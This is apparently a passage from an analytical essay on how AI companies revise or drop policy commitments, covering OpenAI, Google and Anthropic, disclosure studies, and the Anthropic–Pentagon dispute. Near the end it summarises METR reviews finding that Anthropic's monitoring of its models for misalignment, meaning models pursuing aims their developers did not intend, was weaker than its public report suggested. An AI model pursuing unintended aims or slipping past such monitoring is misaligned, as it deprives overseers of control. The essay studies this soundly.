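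xAI's failure to explain these changes looks bad, but it says little about why the company made them. xAI gave no account of the commitments it strengthened either, and there were 23 of those. As with a company that never comments on customers, its silence was the same whatever it had done. A company that explains its improvements and skips its retreats gives readers better grounds for suspicion.

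### What companies must disclose when they revise a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that change their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the EU, companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, including a change log that states how and why the framework changed.

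A company can meet either requirement with a broad statement. "We made our safeguards less prescriptive so that we can adapt them" describes a change and justifies it, but a reader cannot tell which safeguards the company loosened. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that companies completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but there is no sign yet that it made companies' accounts more complete.

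Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change to a commitment, and the direction of the change, in a form that readers can check against the text. OpenAI's list for version 2 would have had 42 entries instead of 12, which would be little burden for a company of its size. Auditors would benefit most, because an auditor who tests a company's conduct against the current framework treats every unannounced deletion as part of the new standard and may never learn that the company once promised more.

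Zhu acknowledges that companies could comply in form only, for example by publishing a redline that marks hundreds of edits without flagging the few that matter. Companies would also have to decide which changes were material, a term that SB 53 does not define. A list of weakened promises would help critics and any lawyers suing the company, so some developers might make fewer specific promises.

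The duty would still change what readers could conclude from an omission. Today's change logs are summaries, and a missing item often means only that the author was writing about broad themes. If the law required a complete list, a weakened commitment would be missing only if somebody had overlooked the change while checking the commitments one by one, judged it immaterial, or decided to hide it. A regulator could then ask the company which of these had happened.

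## Individual deletions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Public arguments about what AI companies intend mostly concern a few words in a usage policy or statement of principles, not the hundreds of framework commitments that Zhu traced. Between January 2024 and April 2026, OpenAI and Google dropped, or appeared to drop, four such passages, and critics drew conclusions about the companies' motives. In contrast, when Anthropic removed a ban on voter targeting in October 2026, it published its new rules five weeks before they took effect.

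### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI barred customers from "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept reported that OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" when it rewrote the policy, and that it now told customers not to harm themselves or others, giving "develop or use weapons" as an example.

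The phrase could have disappeared in a general tidying-up, since OpenAI rewrote the whole page at the same time, but a wish for brevity explains very little. OpenAI cut only three words by removing the military item, and it added two to the weapons example next to it, which went from developing weapons to developing or using them. OpenAI also wrote that "you should have the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", provided customers obey the law and harm nobody, as The Independent reported in *OpenAI*. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about the military risks of AI with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that this put the emphasis on flexibility and legality. Much of what armies do is legal, so replacing the ban with a legal test loosened the rules for them considerably.

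OpenAI gave its reasons in stages. In its changelog entry for that day, it mentioned only clearer policies and more guidance for particular services. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, then told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted universal principles that people could easily remember. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, and instead listed things that nobody, including an army, was allowed to do with the models, such as developing weapons or injuring people. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, Felix wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

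Critics had inferred something close to this. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, said the narrower wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense. She was describing what OpenAI could do, and Felix's second email largely conceded the point. The email is also evidence that OpenAI had a plan, but only for the kind of work it mentions.

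OpenAI's military work has since gone well beyond cybersecurity. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. On 28 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to give the government unrestricted military use of its models, OpenAI signed a deal with the department, by then renamed the Department of War (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). The deal covers OpenAI's models in classified environments.

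OpenAI announced three limits on this work: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it published is looser on weapons. It allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the strength of that limit depends on rules the government writes.

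In July 2026, OpenAI published principles that do not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, but require human judgment for both and closer review for targeting. The company applied them to its existing work with the Department of War and to future contracts. Its usage policy still bans developing, procuring or using weapons, but OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners.

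None of this shows that OpenAI was planning for classified work or targeting in January 2024. The Pentagon agreement came more than two years later, after a dispute between the government and a competitor. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that dispute. It says its approach in the July principles evolved in response to changes in AI, in safeguards and in the threats countries face. OpenAI might say the same if it had planned everything, but the long gap fits a series of decisions better than a single plan.

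The best remaining innocent explanation is that the old ban was too broad. Read literally, it barred helping an army protect its computers or fill in forms. The Intercept found custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform which suggested that US military personnel were already using them for paperwork. The year before, OpenAI had been unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban. Deleting the phrase may therefore have brought the policy closer to what the company already tolerated. But the deletion also gave OpenAI more freedom than the DARPA project required. It could instead have stated which military uses it allowed and which it prohibited, as it did in the July 2026 principles.

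The changelog entry is some evidence of concealment, since nobody could learn from it that the rules for armies had changed. OpenAI's later accounts are more informative. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a short summary for customers, lists the new approval requirements for national security and law enforcement.

### Google's "applications we will not pursue"

Google published its AI Principles in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and dozens resigned. In a section called "applications we will not pursue", the company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

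Some commentators were already concerned about what the document left out. In *What Google's AI Principles Left Out*, a Bloomberg columnist called the weapons pledge explicit but most of the rest vague. He asked which norms on surveillance Google meant, given that governments spy on their own citizens and on one another's leaders. He mainly complained that Google had not promised independent oversight, which Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also called for. He concluded that Google was trying to calm its staff while continuing to win government contracts.

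On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole section. Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* reported that a new section on "responsible development and deployment" had replaced it. In the new section, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms that align with, among other things, "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This is weaker than the old pledges on surveillance and human rights, and nothing replaces the pledge on weapons. Google did not have to justify the change to anyone, because it had never appointed the outside reviewers its critics wanted in 2018.

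Google did publish an explanation, in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it amid complicated geopolitics. They wanted democracies to lead, and companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the deleted pledges. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Engadget got the same response.

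Google's response looks evasive, but it is better evidence that the company did not want to discuss the old promise than that it had a secret deal. The reporters were asking about a change of policy, not a particular contract. Google could also hardly have hoped to hide the removal of a titled section from a well-known public document, and The Washington Post noticed it at once.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and urged Google to put preventing harm ahead of profit. EPIC and AFP pointed to the timing. Donald Trump had taken office two weeks earlier, with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at the inauguration, and had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. That order had required companies to share safety test results, but revoking it did not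 change whether Google could make weapons, so the timing of the revocation is weak evidence of why Google made the change.

Google's earlier conduct is more informative. By 2021 it was again pursuing military business. Engadget says it reportedly made an "aggressive" bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract, and the Pentagon gave it a share the following year. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that Google staff had more than once helped Israel's Defense Ministry expand its use of AI. The weapons pledge was in force throughout, but it covered only technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and Google could argue that cloud computing was not one of them.

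For the same reason, many of Google's later contracts are weak evidence of why it deleted the pledge. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced a contract with Google worth up to $200 million, and that December it gave its staff Google's Gemini model for everyday work. The old principles would probably have allowed most of that work. Anthropic received a contract of the same size in July 2025 while its usage policy still banned weapons, so a company evidently didn't have to delete a weapons ban to win one. A contract for a weapon, or for software mainly meant to help people fire one, would be much better evidence that Google had wanted to use its new freedom.

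Hassabis and Manyika's point about general-purpose technology does not explain the deletion very well. A pledge about a product's principal purpose is hard to apply to a model that can do almost anything, so keeping the pledge would have restricted Google's main models very little. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell general-purpose models, and both still list weapons among their banned uses.

Two explanations remain. Google may have wanted to be free to build things the pledge ruled out, or it may have wanted to show a new administration that it was a willing partner, without having any particular weapon in mind. The blog post is consistent with both, but if Google only wanted goodwill, it could have published the passage on national security and kept the pledge.

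### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax returns

In its tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI gave a mission statement without the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor who studies how non-profits account for their work, noticed the change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported on his criticism for Fortune and added that the word had appeared in every earlier return. That is wrong, as the list of mission statements in the same article shows. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted the text from each return so that readers could see every edit:

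| Return for | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | Will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | The 2021 wording, plus AI "that safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| 2024 | None | No |

OpenAI added "safely" in 2022 and removed it two years later, so the word appeared in only two of the eight earlier returns. Gioino's headline is also slightly wrong, because the nine returns contain six different mission statements, which makes five changes. But all eight earlier returns mentioned safe AI in some form. A reporter could accurately have written that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement after eight years, which is nearly as striking as the claim about "safely".

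OpenAI also cut almost everything else from its mission statement. The statement had been two or three sentences long and had also covered responsible deployment and spreading the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The 2024 version is one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already stated the mission in the same words, apart from the missing apostrophe and a definition of AGI that interrupts the sentence. The company had therefore used this mission statement in public and a longer one in its tax returns for six years, until it put the public version in its 2024 return. The Charter's next sentence begins with a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" directly, but OpenAI did not copy that sentence into the return.

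Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation from its restructuring announcement. The company said that it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and that the new words served the same goal. The explanation is in the past tense and describes the Charter's wording, so it may refer to the change OpenAI made in 2018 rather than the one in its tax return.

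*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* argues that the changes in the return "explicitly signal" that OpenAI puts profits ahead of the safety of its products. This is a strong claim, but Ebrahim has good evidence that investors' interests mattered. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company adopted a more conventional for-profit structure. In October 2025 it agreed on such a structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

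But the restructuring explains why OpenAI deleted "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" much better than it explains why OpenAI deleted "safely". By the time OpenAI filed the return, it had agreed to let investors own ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, and an executive might well have hesitated to sign the old phrase under penalty of perjury. Nothing in the new structure made "safely" untrue. The public also learned little from the deletion of the financial phrase, because the press had already reported the restructuring.

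OpenAI's later conduct is mixed evidence of its intent. Under the restructuring agreement, a safety committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can act on the risks of new products, possibly by halting a release. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not the company's finances. But OpenAI has disbanded its "mission alignment" team, according to the news site Platformer. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they largely supervise themselves. The Foundation now owns only 26% of the company, but it appoints every member of the company's board. Ebrahim notes this power, but he overstates the Foundation's loss when he argues from its 26% stake that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

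His best argument is that if directors must decide safety questions by looking only at the mission, and the mission does not mention safety, outsiders will find it harder to show that the directors have neglected their duty. This would be a reason to restore the word regardless of intent, even if OpenAI removed it only to make its documents match.

That is still the most plausible explanation for the deletion. It accounts for the exact wording of the new sentence and for the removal of so much else, including harmless phrases. OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission on its website, as Ebrahim acknowledges. A company trying to remove its commitment to safety would probably have changed that wording too.

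### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

When Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, reporters compared it with the Charter and found that it left out the promise to stop competing with a safer project. OpenAI had made that promise because it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise would typically apply once a rival trying to build AGI had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

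The new text does mention rivals. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is weaker than the Charter in most respects, because Altman states an expectation rather than a commitment, gives no trigger, and does not say that OpenAI would stop competing. But it is broader in one way, since it suggests that OpenAI might hold back its own work even if it were in the lead, whereas the Charter's promise applied only if somebody else was ahead.

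The two documents also differ in emphasis. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a phrase Altman does not use. He writes much more about putting AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and defends OpenAI's large purchases of computing power as a way to make it cheap. He would be cautious when the effects of AI are uncertain, and relax constraints as evidence accumulates.

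Desmarais reported in Euronews, under a subheading, that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". Her evidence is that the 2026 text does not mention stepping aside, which does not show that OpenAI would refuse to do so. She calls the text an update, as if it were a new edition of the Charter. She also notes that OpenAI faces several strong rivals, including Anthropic, which had recently reached a valuation of $800 billion, and concludes that OpenAI now cares less about AGI than about distributing its products widely.

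The promise is missing from Altman's newer document, but this counts as a deletion only if the Charter is no longer in force. Altman never mentions the Charter, so he neither repeals nor reaffirms it, and the two documents have different titles and formats. Finding the Charter on OpenAI's website would not settle the matter, because companies often leave old documents online as a record. Only a statement from OpenAI could settle it, and neither Altman's text nor Desmarais's report contains one.

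If the new principles replace the Charter, OpenAI handled the change badly. Altman promised to be transparent about such changes, but he does not explain why the company's most specific commitment is missing. He says only that the company has far more influence than it used to. If the Charter still stands, he had nothing to explain, though one sentence saying that it does would have prevented the confusion.

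The passage on working with other AGI efforts was a natural place for Altman to repeat the promise, so its absence is more informative than it would be in a text that did not discuss rivals. He may have left it out because it had become awkward. In 2018 OpenAI was a small laboratory that could imagine another project pulling ahead, but by 2026 it was one of several companies with similar abilities. The closer they all came to AGI, the more often critics could ask whether a rival had met the promise's condition.

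But OpenAI had little need to drop the promise to keep competing. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so the company could have kept the promise without ever agreeing that a rival was safe enough, or close enough to AGI. Its conduct doesn't show that it dropped the promise for this reason either. Taking on Pentagon work after Anthropic's refusal was competitive, but OpenAI did so two months before Altman published the principles, and the promise was about building AGI rather than winning customers. OpenAI would probably have behaved the same way with or without the promise.

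### Anthropic's ban on voter targeting

Anthropic loosened its rules on political campaigns in two steps. Until 2025 it had a broad ban on political uses, and users said the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It announced in *Usage policy update* that it would instead prohibit uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or "involve voter and campaign targeting". The version in force from September 2025 barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

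The company published the next version on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November. Anthropic removed the targeting rule, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* for the marketing news site PPC Land. It also shortened the section's heading, which used to mention "targeted campaign activities" alongside undermining democracy. Anthropic still bans fake endorsements, false information about voting, attempts to suppress turnout, and mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. A campaign can apparently now use Claude to write a truthful letter that plays on what it knows about each voter's income and worries, though it still may not use Claude to send voters letters from a fictitious neighbour.

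Other rules may still restrict some targeting. Customers must obey privacy law and may not track people's online activities without consent. The clause on compiling profiles of individuals for sale without their agreement adds little, because it applies only when the profiles serve a use the policy prohibits, and targeting voters is no longer one.

Brevity cannot explain the deletion, because the policy's universal bans grew from 14 sections to 15 by Rijo's count, including a new one on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic cannot have overlooked the subject either, because when it relaxed its other political rules in 2025, it singled out voter targeting as something it would still prohibit.

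Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the new version, has a section headed "Refocusing our elections section". Anyone who cared about campaign rules could see where to look and had five weeks to do so. But the first two paragraphs of the announcement understate how much the company had changed. Anthropic writes there that most of the updates "are intended to clarify existing rules", and ending a ban goes further than that. It also describes its changes on high-risk uses such as health and finance as clarifying its requirements, but Rijo found that automatically generated content for publication, which used to need human review and disclosure that AI had produced it, is no longer on the high-risk list.

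The timing is evidence that Anthropic did not plan to profit from the 2026 campaigns. The US midterm elections were on 3 November, and the company kept the old ban in force until 12 November. It could have ended the ban in October, when campaigns would have paid most for help. A skeptic might answer that waiting also spared Anthropic some criticism during the election, and that it now has plenty of time before the next one.

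Few Claude.ai users seem to have been breaking the election rules while the ban was in force. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week on the consumer app. About 0.002% contained requests that violated Anthropic's election policies, which is about five conversations if the rate applies to the whole sample. The figure is weak evidence of demand from campaigns, because a campaign that wanted to write to a million voters would more likely connect its own software to the model than use the app.

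The text shows that Anthropic wanted to permit some targeting, but its reason is less clear. It may hope for business from political consultancies, and under the new policy, the rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". Or it may have decided that targeting is harmful only when it is deceptive, which would make a separate ban unnecessary. The growth of the rules on deception supports this second explanation, although in 2025 Anthropic had objected to activity that was "invasive" as well as misleading. OpenAI still bans political campaigning, so the industry has not agreed that truthful targeting is harmless. The new rule has been in force for less than a month, so it is too early to know who will use it.

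Companies sometimes delete text that favours them. Anthropic used to reserve the right to "block or modify" a model's outputs when a customer broke the rules, but now writes only that its safeguards may "block or limit" them. On paper, it has given up the right to alter what a customer receives. Meta made a larger concession in 2024, when it changed its licence to let users train other models on Llama's outputs. Counting only the deletions that free a company from a promise would give a distorted picture of why companies delete text.

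### How strong each inference is

Of these deletions, OpenAI's removal of "military and warfare" from its usage policy is the strongest evidence of intent. The company kept the adjacent ban on weapons, said within a week that it wanted to be able to discuss national security work, and later signed contracts that the old wording would have barred. It clearly wanted to keep the option of military work open. The evidence that it already had a plan is good for the DARPA project but poor for the classified work that began two years later.

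Google's deletion comes next. If the company had no interest in weapons, it could easily have kept the promise it removed. Its explanation for the change mentioned national security, and it had sought military contracts for years. Its deletion ranks below OpenAI's because Google never said it wanted the freedom to build weapons, and because its known contracts since then mostly look like work the old pledge allowed.

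Anthropic's deletion ranks third. It was clearly deliberate, since the company had considered voter targeting a year earlier and chosen to keep the ban. But a deliberate change can reflect a new view of what is harmful as easily as a wish for new customers, and no campaign is yet known to have taken advantage of it. Concealment is also less plausible than in the OpenAI and Google cases, because Anthropic pointed readers to the elections section before the change took effect.

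Altman discussed cooperation with rivals without repeating the promise to stop competing, which is weak evidence that OpenAI has abandoned it. But the Charter may still be in force, and OpenAI could have kept competing under it.

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's tax return is the weakest evidence of the five, although people drew some of the most confident conclusions from it. OpenAI replaced the whole statement with a sentence it had used since 2018, and it would probably have chosen that sentence whether or not its commitment to safety had weakened. The terms of the 2024 funding better support the suspicion that investors have too much influence over the company, because the funding would have become debt if OpenAI had not restructured.

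## Checking omissions against what happened

The inferences about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all assume that what a company writes is connected with what it does. If companies acted the same way with or without a written promise, a missing promise would not be evidence of how they act. We can partly test this assumption against research and disputes from 2025 and 2026.

### AI incidents and securities filings

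Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in regular public filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies had warned in these filings of the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (kappa of 0.92).

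For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after the event. They fell into four categories:

| Category | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of harm in its filings both before and after the incident, so it counts as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. This incident counts as missed because neither filing mentioned that type of harm.

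The 50% figure depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With seven broad groups instead of 24 types, 42% of incidents are missed, and 26% are missed if a warning about any AI harm is enough.

The differences between kinds of harm matter more than the overall figure. Companies disclosed the risk type in their filings for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on a system, but for only 4 of 169 social harms (2%), which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to sources of public information and the concentration of power. To test whether chance could explain this gap, Allmendinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. Companies had warned in advance of 29% of social harms in the shuffled data, compared with 1% in the real data.

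The disclosure rule explains much of this without any bad intent, though a critic could take it as a sign that companies hide the damage they do to society. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. A lawyer who applied the rule honestly would include crashes by self-driving cars, which can bring the maker lawsuits and a recall, and leave out disinformation, which harms the public at large but rarely gives any one person a claim against the company.

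The rule can also explain why a large enough company doesn't mention harms to identifiable people. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

Changes over time also fit this explanation. Before 2024, filings missed 85% of the incidents in which discrimination or toxic content harmed whole groups of people. Since then they have missed 3%, while continuing to miss 96% of social harms. People can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere over discrimination, whereas companies mainly worried about embarrassment would hardly have started with it.

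Some companies may still have left out harms that threatened their profits, because Allmendinger and colleagues knew what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them. The study also covers only SEC registrants, so it excludes OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet.

It also cannot show whether silence about a risk makes an incident more likely, because it starts from incidents that happened. That would require counting the companies that left out a risk and had no incident. Tesla had warned about the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, which were mostly accidents involving its driver-assistance features. This suggests that companies warn about risks they know they face. Earlier research on cybersecurity, which Allmendinger and colleagues review, similarly found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches,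 so a company that did not mention cyberattacks was probably somewhat less likely to be breached.

Critics infer the reverse from a missing ban, and both inferences can be right, because a company admits to a danger when it warns of a risk but gives up some freedom when it adopts a ban. The cybersecurity result also shows that the link between warnings and actual risk can weaken. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were much exposed to them, and the warnings predicted breaches less well. California's list of ten required subjects could have the same effect on safety frameworks, since a passage that every developer has to include reveals little about any of them.

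### Promises to the White House

Securities filings describe risks, but most arguments about AI company principles concern promises. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models, share information about dangers and protect model weights from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every indicator for each company. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest.

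The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others met more than two of the three indicators.)

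A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their compliance, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

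Some scores are too high. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

So the 53% shows how much doubt remains about a company's conduct after it has made a public promise to a government, not the share of promises that companies kept. All sixteen companies made the same promises, so the wording can't account for why their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The type of company explains more of the difference, since the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74% and the other ten averaged 41%.

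Commercial incentives seem to matter too. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

If companies often break their promises, the lack of a promise predicts little. Suppose half of all companies promise a certain safety practice, and 40% of the rest follow it anyway. If every company that promised the practice followed it, 70% of all companies would do so, and learning that a company had made no promise would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that it follows the practice from 70% to 40%. If only 53% of those companies kept their promise, the estimate would fall from about 47% to 40%. The 40% is invented, because Wang and colleagues did not score any companies outside the agreement. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much the promises changed what companies did.

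The White House commitments were also unusually vague. Whether a company "empowers" its safety team is a matter of judgment, but anyone with access to the records can check whether it tested a model before releasing it. Missing promises should be better evidence when they are ones that could be checked in this way.

### When outsiders see more than the public

Researchers can sometimes compare a public document with what the company left out of it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since early 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

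In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to some non-public material as well as Anthropic's report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. One flaw was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey.

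METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because its own later tests suggested that the model could not do the work and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. The second reason is a fairly good argument from silence, because many people were using the model and the automation of a whole field of research would be hard to overlook.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), deals more directly with withheld evidence. It examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers, working for METR, used the company's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version lacked. These examples led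 them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their overall judgement still matched Anthropic's. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples changed their view of the monitoring but not their conclusion, so someone who had only the public report would have estimated the risk about right while trusting the monitoring too much.

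In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a much more extensive examination for which Anthropic had supplied a private version of the report and a lot of other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

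Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's wider findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is believable for a company with competitors, and Anthropic had agreed that METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every argument.

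In the October and November reviews, access to private evidence made METR more worried on a particular point but left its estimate of the overall risk unchanged. This somewhat supports the idea that companies leave out what flatters them least. But all these reviews concern one company, which gave its critics access. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review. It made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions, but a company with a veto could prevent outsiders from ever seeing the most damaging reviews.

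Oversight that a company has put in writing can also lose influence without any change to the text. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company still has ethics reviews and committees but they have little effect on decisions. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. The controversies he discusses include prominent ethics researchers leaving Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI.

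Frimpong finds the same problems across the cases: ethics staff with less authority, fewer ways to take a concern to senior people, pressure to release products quickly, and responsibility scattered among departments. These problems can arise without any change to a company's principles, so someone who compares two versions and finds no deletions might wrongly conclude that nothing at the company had changed.

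His evidence cannot establish that competition caused the decline. He chose companies that faced intense competition, so he has no company facing less of it to compare them with, and he presents the study as an exploration of how organisations work, not a test of cause and effect. Also, when oversight fails, resignations and public quarrels make news, whereas a committee that quietly stopped a bad product would be much less likely to appear in his sources.

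### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is a rare test of whether a company will keep a written limit when doing so is expensive. The courts' account draws on documents from both sides, and the main facts are uncontested.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

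On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department presented the label as a matter of national security. Anthropic disputed that purpose and challenged the label in two courts, with opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called it "unlawful retaliation". She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising its position in the negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

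On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was then weighing its options.

Whether the government acted lawfully has little bearing on whether the text was binding. Anthropic could have kept its customer by accepting one phrase, but it lost the business instead. In October, Amodei listed the clash among the company's decisions that had helped safety at great commercial cost. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) notes that Amodei himself pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Anthropic may, for instance, have wanted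 to keep the loyalty of its staff. For predicting conduct, the motive matters less than the fact that the company kept to the limits under pressure.

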